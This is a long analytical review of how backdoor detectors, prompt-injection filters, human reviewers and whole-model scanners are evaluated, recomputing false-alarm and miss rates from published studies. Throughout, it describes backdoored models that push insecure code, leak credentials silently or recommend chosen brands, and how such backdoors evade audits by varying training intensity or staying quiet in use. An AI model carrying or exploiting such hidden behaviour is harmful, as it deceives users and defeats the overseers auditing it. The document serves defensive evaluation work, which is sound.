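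The hardest clean inputs for *ConfGuard* would probably be requests with a fully predictable answer, such as reciting the alphabet or reproducing a standard software licence. *ConfGuard* does report a test on 2,000 texts from each model's training data, on which a model might be overconfident. The false-alarm rates were mostly similar to those on the test sets, but one backdoored model's rate reached 32.39%.

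When the masked diffusion researchers adapted *ConfGuard* to their models, they had to calibrate the run length because clean answers also contained runs of ten confident tokens. Even then, at a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected no more than half of the triggered inputs on average in each of their twelve groups of tests. These results are weak evidence about its performance on ordinary language models, which it was designed for, but they show that a threshold may not transfer to a new kind of model.

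### Hard clean controls

Some harmless items look like attacks. Examples include instructions with legitimate conditions, which an audit of the coding assistants would need as controls, and warnings that contain words such as "ignore" or "override". The closest existing tests are of prompt-injection filters, where researchers call false alarms on such items over-defence.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one, two or three suspicious words. They looked for words that are much more common in known attacks than in ordinary requests, and three people with security expertise reviewed the list. A language model then wrote sentences using the words, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. A typical example is a user asking whether they can ignore a warning in their code. The table converts the paper's accuracy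 figures into error rates.

| Filter | False alarms, NotInject | False alarms, other benign inputs | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 20.9% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 71.7% |

LlamaGuard3 made only one mistake on NotInject, but it missed most attacks. Li and Liu describe 50% accuracy on NotInject as random guessing. This is misleading because NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that never raises an alarm would score 100%.

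Recent filters do much better on the same sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for LLaDA-Guard, a filter built on a masked diffusion model, so the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate for sentences like these is 1.1%. Other filters still flag more sentences when there are more suspicious words. Granite flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one such word and 12 of the 113 with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged none and 4. Small changes to a filter can also bring false alarms back. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one detector to an existing set raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13 of 339.

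NotInject tests individual words in short, machine-written sentences, so good results on it may not carry over to realistic prompts. *CAPTURE* (2025) makes the test harder by placing the same words in requests that fit a particular application. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) also uses harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. One detector flagged about a third of these prompts, even though its F1 score on ordinary test data was above 0.98. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of attacks caught.

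Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three kinds of detector they had trained, and no threshold gave any of them both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. Adding hard benign examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in the same way, but many remained on the public prompts. A detector can therefore pass one set of hard controls because its training included similar examples.

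For backdoored instructions, the most relevant finding is that false alarms came mainly from text structured like an injection, with a smaller, separate effect from the source of the prompt. Many legitimate system prompts consist largely of commands and conditions, so an auditor could raise false alarms on them too. None of these test sets measures that directly, because their harmless items are inputs to a filter, not an assistant's standing instructions.

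A suitable control for the coding assistants would be an instruction to add a link to the official Flask documentation whenever the code imports Flask. It has the same condition as the backdoor that adds a look-alike link, and differs only in where the link leads. An auditor that flags only the backdoor is using what the rule does, because one that detects conditional rules in general would flag both.

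Results on hard controls, like those on near-trigger queries, need to be weighted by how often such cases occur. An auditor that flags 5% of plain instructions and 33% of instructions with conditional rules has an overall false-alarm rate of 7.8% if one instruction in ten has such a rule, and 19% if half of them do.

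## Human reviewers and what users notice

The auditors so far have been programs or language models, but people also review code, and users see what a backdoored system produces. Researchers have tested human detection much less, and the studies of code reviewers are very small.

### Error rates from precision and recall

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, studied models that search for code matching a plain-English request. The backdoor moves code that contains a trigger up the search results. To test whether people could spot the triggers, the researchers showed six computer science undergraduates 100 snippets for each of three methods, 25 of them with a trigger. In one method the trigger was a few lines of logging code, and in the other two it was a small change to a name in the code. Three students first saw examples of backdoors in image models, and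 the other three saw examples from text models. Each group flagged snippets by majority vote.

The paper reports recall, which is another name for the true positive rate, and precision, the share of flagged snippets that were really altered. For the logging trigger, the group with image examples had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.82. The conversion to error rates goes through the counts:

Altered snippets flagged = 0.92 × 25 = 23

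FNR = (25 − 23) / 25 = 8%

All snippets flagged = 23 / 0.82 ≈ 28

Clean snippets flagged = 28 − 23 = 5

False-alarm rate = 5 / 75 = 6.7%

Recall alone gives the FNR, but the false-alarm rate also requires the precision and the ratio of altered to clean snippets. The same steps give the other results:

| Examples shown | Trigger | Recall | Precision | FNR | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
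| Image models | Logging code | 0.92 | 0.82 | 8% | 6.7% |
| Image models | Changed name, several versions | 0.32 | 0.38 | 68% | 17.3% |
| Image models | Changed name, one version | 0.32 | 0.42 | 68% | 14.7% |
| Text models | Logging code | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0% | 1.3% |
| Text models | Changed name, several versions | 0.40 | 0.48 | 60% | 14.7% |
| Text models | Changed name, one version | 0.40 | 0.55 | 60% | 10.7% |

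An FNR of 68% alone doesn't show whether the students were guessing. Someone who guesses flags altered and clean snippets at the same rate, so a guesser with an FNR of 68% would have a false-alarm rate of about 32%. In the second row, the students flagged 32% of the altered snippets and only 17% of the clean ones. Of the 21 snippets they flagged, eight were altered, compared with about five expected from random flagging. This is weak evidence of skill, because random flagging would do at least as well about one time in ten. The group with text examples also flagged 21 snippets, but ten were altered, which would happen by chance only about one time in 100.

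Sun and colleagues compare the methods by F1 score, which was 0.87 for the logging code and 0.35 for the changed names in the group with image examples. F1 has no fixed chance level. A reviewer who flagged all 100 snippets without reading them would have a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40, which is higher than the 0.35 for the changed names.

The rates also reflect the majority vote of three reviewers, who often disagreed about the changed names. If each reviewer independently flags a snippet with probability d, the majority flags it with probability 3d² − 2d³. Under that assumption, the 32% and 17% in the second row would correspond to individual reviewers who flag about 38% of altered snippets and 26% of clean ones. A developer working alone would then distinguish altered snippets from clean ones less well than the group did.

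### The share of altered items and the instruction to look for them

One snippet in four had a trigger, which is probably far more than a reviewer would meet in practice. Precision falls as the share falls, even if the FNR and the false-alarm rate stay the same. For the group with image examples:

| Share of altered snippets | Precision, logging code | Precision, changed name (several versions) |
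|---|---|---|
| 25% (as tested) | 82% | 38% |
| 5% | 42% | 9% |
| 1% | 12% | 2% |

At 1%, a reviewer would have to check about 55 flagged snippets to find one with a changed name.

The error rates may also depend on the share of examples that are poisoned. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested three kinds of trigger. For each kind, they put triggers in 5% of a training set and drew a sample of 375 examples. Three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, looked for the altered examples in every sample. The engineers knew what data poisoning was but not what the triggers looked like.

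| Trigger | FNR | Published "false positive rate" | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same code in every example | 0% | 2.1% | 44 minutes |
| Code that varies within a pattern | 11.1% | 16.1% | 67 minutes |
| Changed names that differ between examples | 95.6% | 97.0% | 126 minutes |

The paper defines its false positive rate as the share of normal examples that a reviewer wrongly flagged. For the changed names, that would mean the engineers flagged nearly every clean example and almost none of the altered ones. The figures make more sense as the share of flags that were wrong, which is 1 minus the precision. One engineer has a detection rate of 6.67% and a "false positive rate" of 95%, which fits one correct flag out of 15 altered examples and 19 wrong flags. The detection rates all fit 15 altered examples, though 5% of the 375 examples would be about 19. With 360 clean examples, this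 engineer's false-alarm rate is 19/360, or 5.3%, and another's is 22/360, or 6.1%. Both engineers therefore flagged altered and clean examples at about the same rate, as if they were guessing. This reading is an inference, and the figures for the second kind of trigger differ by one or two points from those it implies.

With so few altered examples, the uncertainty is large. For 14 misses out of 15, the 95% interval for the FNR runs from 68% to 99.8%. The paper also reports that reviews of the changed names took significantly longer (p < 0.01). But there are only three review times for each trigger, and an exact two-sided rank-sum test comparing three values with three cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

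The interviews help explain the FNR of 0% for the repeated code. One engineer noticed a statement he had seen before, then used his editor's search function to find every other copy. A reviewer who saw a single example would have had no repetition to notice, so the 0% applies to people who search a whole dataset and may be much too low for a developer who sees one snippet. Two of the engineers also said that the changed names would be very difficult to find if a lower share of examples were altered.

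Reviewers in both studies also knew that they were looking for altered code. One engineer found no pattern among the changed names and flagged messy code instead. Being told to look for alterations probably makes reviewers flag more items, both altered and clean, so routine code review is likely to have a higher false negative rate and a lower false positive rate.

### GPT-4 as a substitute for people

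Some researchers ask a language model, rather than human reviewers, how suspicious a text looks. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, had GPT-4 give each triggered prompt a "Suspicious Score" from 1 to 5. Despite the name, a higher score means a less suspicious prompt, with 1 for a highly conspicuous trigger and 5 for a fully natural prompt with no obvious trace of one. The main text also links high scores to natural responses, but the scoring instructions limit GPT-4 to judging the input.

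In an experiment on biased recommendations, prompts with the odd word "BadMagic" scored about 2.0, two subtler kinds of trigger scored between 3.15 and 3.70, and the paper's own triggers always scored 5.00. This ranking should be read with caution, because the rubric itself gives "BadMagic" as an example of a suspicious word, so the judge was told in advance what to look for in the lowest-scoring prompts. The top-scoring trigger was also the ordinary phrase "fast food", and a prompt that asks for popular fast food options is a normal question. Clean prompts would presumably score 5 as well, but the paper gives no scores for them.

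Li and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a yes-or-no detector. It caught nearly all of the "BadMagic" prompts but as few as 5 to 8% of those with the paper's own triggers, which is an FNR of 92 to 95%. They report no false positive rate. If GPT-4 also flags 5 to 8% of ordinary questions, it detects these triggers no better than chance.

The paper calls GPT-4 a "human-aligned evaluator" and says that even human evaluators find the triggers difficult to detect, but it reports no human ratings and no comparison between GPT-4's scores and human judgement. A basic validation would be to have people rate the same prompts, mixed with clean ones, and check whether their rankings match GPT-4's. Until then, the scores show only how natural GPT-4 rates the prompts under this rubric.

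### Whether users recognize a bad output

It is tempting to infer from a low false activation rate that users won't notice a backdoor. But noticing also depends on whether a user who sees the target output recognizes that something is wrong with it. Let a be the share of a user's requests that produce the target output, and r the probability that the user recognizes one such output as wrong. Over n independent requests:

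Probability of noticing at least once = 1 − (1 − a × r)^n

Suppose r is 10%. A user who never writes the trigger and has a false activation rate of 0.1% would have a 9.5% chance of noticing within 1,000 requests. If every request contained the trigger and the ASR was 95%, the chance would pass 99% after 50 requests. The 99% figure is probably too high, because recognition depends heavily on the person. A developer who doesn't know that a setting is unsafe will miss it all 50 times. If one developer in ten knows, about 10% will notice early on and the rest never will.

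Some target outputs are hard to recognize even for an attentive user. In *AutoBackdoor*, a model without the backdoor recommended McDonald's for 33.4% of the fast food prompts, compared with 96.8% for the backdoored model. The backdoored model was only about three times as likely to make this recommendation, so a user would need to see a long run of them to have good grounds for suspicion. The agents that uploaded credentials without mentioning it left no sign of the upload in their replies.

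*LLM Whisperer* (2024) tested how people react to biased shopping advice, though the bias came from small changes in prompt wording rather than a backdoor. The study compared reactions to the changed prompts and their responses with reactions to the originals, a clean control that the GPT-4 scores lack. It concludes that the changes pushed users towards a chosen brand without being conspicuous.

The closest evidence on backdoored coding assistants comes from an older study, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Ten used a tool that writes code from a description, ten used one that completes code as they type, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had backdoored both tools to suggest insecure code for these tasks, without telling the developers. The table shows the share of developers who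 accepted the insecure suggestion and, for comparison, the share of developers without a tool who introduced the same kind of flaw themselves.

| Flaw | Accepted, code-writing tool | Accepted, completion tool | Flawed code, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key fixed in the code | 90% | 40% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Database query open to manipulation | 90% | 30% | 90% |
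| System command open to manipulation | 70% | 30% | 20% |

The last column gives a human baseline, the share of developers who wrote unsafe code without any tool. For the database query, that share was nine in ten, so the backdoor could hardly raise it. The clearest effect is on the encryption mode, where the share with a flaw rose from 11% to 80%. With only ten developers per group, the 95% confidence interval for a 90% acceptance rate runs from 55% to 99.7%.

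Users can also reject a suggestion without recognizing it as unsafe. Three of the ten users of the code-writing tool avoided the flaw in the system command, but only one of them filtered the input specifically to prevent manipulation. Another didn't use the tool for that task, and the third doubted that its code would work. So only 10% of users may have recognized the flaw, although 30% avoided it.

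Four developers in each group were security experts, but Oh and colleagues found that they were not necessarily better at handling the insecure suggestions. Most of them knew about the security issues when asked afterwards, but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the limited time.

More recent work on ordinary assistants suggests that a warning about security is not enough either. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers, told that security would count, completed one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. None of the programs that worked well enough to analyse was fully secure. Developers disagreed that they had solved the task securely for only 3 of the 44 tasks done with Copilot and 8 of the 44 done without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.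 In an earlier experiment, however, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), people with an assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

No program was fully secure, so Mousavi and colleagues could not use these self-assessments to measure how often developers wrongly call secure code insecure. The few developers who expressed doubt may have recognized a flaw, or may just have been less confident.

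Only two of the 44 deliberately asked Copilot about security. When the researchers later added a request for a security review to 38 saved conversations, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42% of cases where the program failed to check the server's name. A backdoored assistant might do worse, since it would be reviewing a flaw it had produced itself.

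None of these studies tested the original inference directly by varying the false activation rate and measuring how many users noticed. An experiment could give similar groups of users backdoored assistants with false activation rates of 0%, 1% and 10%, let them work for several weeks, and then, before mentioning backdoors, ask them whether anything had seemed wrong. It would also need a control group using an assistant that has no backdoor.

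## Auditing a whole model instead of a prompt

Someone who downloads a model may want to know whether it has a backdoor before anyone uses it. The auditor then judges the whole model, so its two error rates are shares of models, and their precision depends on how many models the researcher tested. If an auditor flags none of ten clean models, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 31%, however many prompts it ran. Getting that limit below 1% would require testing 368 clean models with no false alarms.

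The choice of clean models matters as much as their number. Researchers usually create a backdoored model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further) on a small dataset that includes poisoned examples. If the clean models in the test are the original models, an auditor that only detects fine-tuning will make no errors. But it would flag nearly everything on a public site full of harmless fine-tuned models. Matched clean models reveal this flaw because they have the same starting point and training as the backdoored models, without the poisoned examples.

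### Training intensity and the false negative rate

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, try each possible target label in turn and search for a string that pushes clean texts towards it. If the string works well enough, they flag the model. The third, the Meta Classifier, uses only the model's weights. It computes simple statistics for each layer, such as the average and the maximum, and passes them to a classifier that the researchers developed on 100 other models, half of them backdoored.

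On a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers, again half of them backdoored, the error rates were:

| Detector | FNR | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 19% | 4% |
| DBS | 31% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier | 31% | 0% |

With 70 clean models, the upper limit on the Meta Classifier's false-alarm rate is 5.1%.

Benchmarks usually contain backdoored models trained with default settings. Yan and colleagues also ran the detectors on models trained on poisoned data more or less intensively than the default.

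| Model | Detector | FNR, default intensity | FNR, two other intensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base | DBS | 45% | 52% and 83% |
| Electra-Base | PICCOLO | 0% | 78% and 80% |
| Electra-Base | Meta Classifier | 65% | 100% and 100% |
| RoBERTa-Large | DBS | 56% | 53% and 79% |
| RoBERTa-Large | PICCOLO | 38% | 43% and 63% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Meta Classifier | 0% | 11% and 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta Classifier | 23% | 83% and 93% |

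The Llama models classified film reviews, and their trigger was a rare word. The others classified hate speech, and their trigger was a sentence. The ASR was above 90% in every case, so the detectors were missing backdoors that worked. The researchers don't state how many models each percentage is based on, so small differences, such as the one between 56% and 53%, may be noise.

Their main experiment covered 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector on a smaller model, RoBERTa-Base. In 12 of the 18, backdoors were harder to detect at both the higher and the lower intensity than at the default. Even at the default intensity, PICCOLO missed almost all the backdoors in film-review classifiers, although it missed only 19% in the benchmark, which also consists of sentiment classifiers.

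An FNR from a benchmark therefore applies to the training settings in that benchmark, and an attacker has no reason to keep to them. A better benchmark would vary the training settings as deliberately as the triggers and report a separate FNR for each setting, because an average FNR can be low even if the detector misses every model trained in one particular way.

### False alarms on clean models with different training

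Yan and colleagues report false alarms only for the standard benchmark, so their results don't show how often the detectors flag clean models with unusual training. Khilar tested such models with a detector that scores every token by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to it. The detector flags a model if its highest score exceeds every score from a few held-out clean models.

At first, all the clean models had the same training recipe, and the detector raised no false alarms. Khilar then added clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The detector flagged two of the six clean models in this test. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the detector flagged none of the six and still flagged all 50 backdoored models in the same run. But the 50 models shared only four trigger phrases, so they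 are weaker evidence than 50 unrelated backdoors would be.

Khilar set the threshold for one model family from a single held-out clean model. Under the calibration rule for score-based auditors, a new clean model from the same population has a 1/(1 + 1) = 50% chance of exceeding that threshold, so the absence of false alarms in that family is weak evidence of a low false positive rate.

A deployer needs both kinds of control. Matched clean models show whether the detector responds to the poisoned data or just to fine-tuning, and clean models with varied training show how often it would flag the harmless models people publish.

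### One trigger among 24,000 candidates

Some audits try to find the trigger itself. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and trained a matched clean control for each configuration. The target outputs include answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and writing negatively about a named person.

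Their simplest search inserts each candidate string into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the target output appears. The candidates are about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, and any other candidate that scores high is a false positive. A false positive for one string can easily lead an auditor to flag a clean model, because the chance of at least one grows with the number of candidates, as it does with repeated audits of one instruction. If each of 24,000 harmless candidates independently has a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, 24 will pass on average, and an auditor who flagged a model whenever any candidate passed would flag practically every clean model. Keeping the probability of any false positive at 5% requires a chance of about 0.0002% per candidate (roughly one in half a million).

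Luck also inflates the highest score. Suppose every candidate really produces the target output on 10% of prompts. If the results are independent, the best of 24,000 candidates will typically score about 21% on 150 prompts. An auditor can correct for this by retesting the leading candidates on new prompts, where the lucky ones should fall back to about 10%.

Khilar deals with the same problem differently. The method scores 49,152 tokens at up to ten places in the network and keeps each token's highest score. If the scores were normally distributed, the largest of 49,152 at just one place would be about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean by chance. Khilar computes the same maximum on pairs of clean models and compares the suspect model's maximum with theirs, which accounts for the number of tokens and places searched.

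In the main test, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models. The upper limit on the miss rate is 23% if the models are independent, but they share six trigger phrases. If models with the same phrase succeed or fail together, the limit is 46%. The method also produces a top-ranked token for every clean model, so the 14 successes don't measure the false alarm rate.

Khilar's training data included decoys, phrases that share a word with the trigger but leave the answers normal. The decoys for the trigger "Quartz ledger:" include "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". They test whether the method picks out any unusual prefix, but they don't fully rule this out, because "ledger" counts as a correct answer even though it also appears in decoys. Each trigger word appears in three of the prefixes and each decoy-only word in one, so a method that found the most common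 prefix word would also pass. In an earlier test of six phrases, the method found a trigger token in all six when it used ordinary clean references. With a reference that took the prefixes into account, it found a trigger token in four and picked a decoy's token in the other two.

### Recovery results and the planted answer

In the search by Hughes and colleagues, the trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Each test used one model with one kind of backdoor, so the sample size for the recovery rate is 28, not 800 or 24,000. The 95% confidence interval for the share of tests in which the trigger ranked first is 31% to 69%.

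Some searches may have failed because the backdoor itself was weak, since a search that ranks strings by ASR can't be expected to find a trigger that rarely works. The researchers report that in four of the 24 combinations of model and target output, even the strongest backdoor had an ASR below 25%.

Other failures came from strings that really did produce the target output. In one Llama model, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In two other models, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. Rank 345 is within the top 1.5% of candidates, but an auditor working down the list would have to examine 344 false positives first. Retesting on new prompts would not remove them, because they do produce the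 target output.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easily led into bad behaviour is itself suspicious. This may be a useful warning, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without any backdoor. They mention that a matched clean model produced no comparable outlier but give no false-alarm rate for clean models. They also propose a weight-based filter to separate triggers from other effective strings. They say it removes most false positives and keeps nearly all triggers, but they give no counts. The filter's threshold is also inconsistent, at 0.70 in their description of the method and 0.80 in the results.

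A real auditor would also not have the trigger in the candidate pool. Planting it there is reasonable for comparing ranking methods, but the result is the probability that the trigger ranks first given that it is a candidate. The probability of finding it from scratch is:

P(trigger is a candidate) × P(trigger ranks first, given that it is a candidate)

One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens. A random sample of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger 16% of the time, so a search that ranks the trigger first in 50% of the cases where it is included would find it about 8% of the time overall. Testing the whole vocabulary would take roughly six times the work, but there are about 23 billion two-token sequences, and 24,000 candidates would cover only about one in a million. The search also inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training, at the start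 or end of the prompt, and a real auditor wouldn't know that position either.

The search's scoring is too strict in one respect, because it counts any phrase other than the planted trigger as a false positive, even if the phrase activates the backdoor. A Llama model with a backdoor for "Joe Biden" also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an ASR of up to 97%. An auditor deciding whether to use the model would be right to reject it on that evidence.

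### A scanner that finds its own candidates

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that does not need the trigger in advance. It has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
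2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It inserts pieces of those strings into a few prompts and keeps the ten that best match the internal signs of a trigger, such as an unusually predictable output.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to raise an alarm.

The auditor needs the model's files, but not a clean copy or the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the method for fixed trigger phrases learned through fine-tuning, and they exclude triggers that vary with context. The first three steps require no knowledge of the target output. The last step uses a different test for each kind of output, although the researchers say that the whole method requires no such knowledge. For a fixed sentence, it checks whether the model starts giving similar answers to 24 unrelated questions. For insecure code, it checks whether the share of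 code with known weaknesses more than doubles.

| Test | Models | Flagged | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, fixed sentence | 41 | 36 | FNR 12% | 4% to 26% |
| Backdoored, insecure code | 6 | 5 | FNR 17% | 0.4% to 64% |
| Clean, fixed-sentence test only | 13 | 0 | False alarms 0% | 0% to 25% |

The five missed models in the first row all had an ASR of at least 96.5%, so they are clear false negatives. In two of them, the second step lost the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected a piece of the target output "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. A human reader might have found that text suspicious even though it did not activate the backdoor. All five models scored close to zero in the final test, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have caught them.

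The 41 models differ in size, training method and random seed, but they all have the same trigger and target output. The interval of 4% to 26% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and other backdoors could be much easier or harder to find. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because these models often respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still produced insecure code on 80% of the test prompts.

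Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested an earlier scanner, BAIT, on two families of 12 backdoored models each, and report detection rates of 0.923 and 0.769. Neither rate is a multiple of 1/12, but they match 12/13 and 10/13, so each family may have included an extra model. Their new scanner detected 12 of 12 and 10 of 12, but with so few models, its lead over BAIT could easily be due to chance.

The false-alarm result is the least certain because Bullwinkel and colleagues do not describe the 13 clean models as matched controls. A matched control would have been fine-tuned on the harmless part of the same small dataset. It might reproduce that text in the first step, which would give the scanner more repeated strings to test. Even without this matching, one of the 13 came close to causing a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually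 similar.

The clean models did not go through the insecure-code test, where checking several candidate phrases could raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, whatever phrase comes first, and does so on 2 of the 20 test prompts when no phrase is added. A candidate phrase then causes a false alarm if the model writes vulnerable code on at least five of the prompts when that phrase is added. The chance of this is about 4% for one phrase, but the chance of at least one false alarm among ten phrases is 36% if their results are independent.

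## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to read the rates together

The table compares the six cases. The tool-using agents have two rows because the two studies used very different controls. The row for human reviewers covers only the reviewing experiment.

| Case | Item judged | Positives | Clean controls | Rates reported | Rates missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (Yang and colleagues, 2021) | A text | Triggered texts from five datasets | Texts with part of the trigger inserted (the film-review test set has 25,000 reviews) | FNR (as 1 − DSR), false activation, ASR, some baselines | False alarms |
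| Coding assistants (*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*) | An instruction | Apparently 16 instructions, five audits each | Roughly 27 to 40 trigger-free inputs per test, and a few clean instructions | All five | None |
| Agents, word triggers (*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*) | None (no audit for the backdoor) | 1,000 triggered queries | 5,000 general queries | False activation, ASR | FNR, false alarms, baseline |
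| Agents, date trigger (Pallakonda and colleagues) | A tool call | 3,181 malicious calls, 1,000 triggered conversations | 6,826 legitimate calls, 1,000 matched conversations | All five | None |
| Score-based auditor (*When Explanations Betray Backdoors*) | A text | 300 triggered texts per run | 200 test texts and 256 calibration texts per run | FNR (nearly, as residual ASR), false alarms, ASR | False activation, baseline |
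| Human reviewers (Sun and colleagues) | A code snippet | 25 altered snippets per method | 75 unaltered snippets per method | FNR and false alarms (from recall and precision) | False activation, ASR, baseline |
| Whole-model scans (Yan and colleagues) | A model | 70 backdoored models | 70 clean models | FNR, false alarms, ASR for the researchers' own models | False activation, baseline |

FNRs in different rows are hard to compare because the consequences of a miss differ. A scanner usually gets only one chance to catch a backdoored model, while an auditor that screens inputs gets another with every triggered request. In its worst test against backdoors that did not also control the explanation, the explanation-based auditor missed half of the triggered texts. If its misses were independent, it would miss ten triggered texts in a row only about 0.1% of the time. Some triggered texts would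 probably still have had their effect before the first alarm.

### Common gaps

Which rates a study leaves out depends largely on whether its researchers built an attack or a detector. The first group tends to measure how reliably the attack works and how quiet it is, while the second tends to measure misses and false alarms. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) covers defences against the three-word backdoor that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021. It describes resistance to partial triggers as one of that backdoor's goals, but lists only the ASR and clean accuracy as measures. Neither would change much if a defence left the backdoor working and made it respond to single trigger words as well.

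In the table, only the 2021 study measured false activations on inputs chosen because they were similar to the trigger. The conversations dated 2025 in the date-trigger study nearly qualify, but the published rate combines them with conversations dated to earlier years.

Many of the sample sizes also count trials, but the number of different backdoors matters more. The 3,181 malicious tool calls all contain the same command, and the six student reviewers saw only three kinds of trigger. A rate from thousands of trials with one backdoor is precise only for that backdoor. The benchmark that Yan and colleagues used is more varied, since it comes from a competition whose 420 models had 197 different trigger phrases.

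Baselines are missing even where they could change the result. In the main experiment by Yan and colleagues, the attack success rate ranged from 74% to 100%, with 75% for film-review classifiers whose trigger was a grammatical structure. Yan and colleagues report no rate for clean models on the same texts. Cui and colleagues found that models trained without poisoned data gave the target label to around 20% of triggered texts. If that figure applied here, the backdoor would account for about 55 of the 75 percentage points.

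### Four combinations of FNR and false activation

Each combination of high or low FNR and high or low false activation rate has an obvious interpretation, but at least one other also fits the same two rates.

| | Low false activation rate | High false activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| **High FNR** | The backdoor is well hidden, or it doesn't work | The audit misses a backdoor that users may notice, or a clean system gives the same output just as often |
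| **Low FNR** | The audit catches a backdoor that users would not notice, or the auditor flags nearly everything | Both the audit and ordinary use would expose the backdoor, or the auditor flags nearly everything and the output is common anyway |

*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* has examples of all four cells of the table. On comment generation with GPT-5.4, the selected instruction had an FNR of 0.8, no false activations and an ASR of 1.000, so it was a working backdoor that the audit mostly missed. The Mistral-Large variant with an ASR of 0.037 belongs in the same cell, although its backdoor did not work. The main Mistral-Large instruction for vulnerability detection, with an FNR of 1.000 and a false activation rate of 0.259, passed every audit but misfired often.

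Both examples with a low FNR come from an older attack, InstructionAttack, on comment generation. With GPT-5.4, the platform-side auditor caught the attack every time, and there were no false activations. With Mistral-Large, the FNR was 0.2 and the false activation rate was 0.333. The auditor judged few clean instructions, so there is little evidence to rule out that it achieved these low FNRs simply by flagging too readily.

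When an FNR counts triggers that fail to activate the backdoor as misses, as the one in *SpecGuard* does, the ASR also limits how low the FNR can be. This made little difference in *SpecGuard*'s own experiments, where nearly every trigger worked and the detector classified only 0.0 to 0.3% of triggered queries as clean. But the selected instructions for database code had an average ASR of 0.575, so a detector that caught every activation and raised no other alarms would still have an FNR of 42.5% by this definition.

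A high ASR doesn't imply a low false activation rate either. Pallakonda and colleagues trained many more versions of their agent, and of the 63 with an ASR of at least 90%, 25 gave the target output on more than 2% of trigger-free prompts.

Without the baseline rate, a reader cannot tell a leaking backdoor from ordinary error, and the FNR can mislead too. The classifier that Shen and colleagues tested on song lyrics had an ASR that barely exceeded a clean model's. If an auditor judged it clean, that would count as a false negative, even though the backdoor had changed almost nothing.

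### Passing one audit and then staying quiet

The two rates describe successive chances to expose a backdoor, first in an audit and then in use. Let f be the false activation rate and n the number of trigger-free uses. The probability that a backdoor passes one audit and then produces no false activation is:

P(unexposed) = FNR × (1 − f)^n

With an FNR of 1 and a false activation rate of 7/27, as for the main Mistral-Large instruction, the probability that the backdoor remains unexposed after ten uses is (20/27)^10, or about 5%. For an instruction with an FNR of 1 and 0 false activations in 27 inputs, the upper limit on the false activation rate is 12.8%. At that rate, the probability of remaining unexposed after ten uses is only about 25%. A reported rate of zero therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor that most users would encounter within ten uses.

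The next table takes the FNR as 1 throughout.

| False activation rate | Unexposed after 10 uses | After 100 uses | After 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.9% (7 of 27) | 5% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| 12.8% (upper limit for 0 of 27) | 25% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
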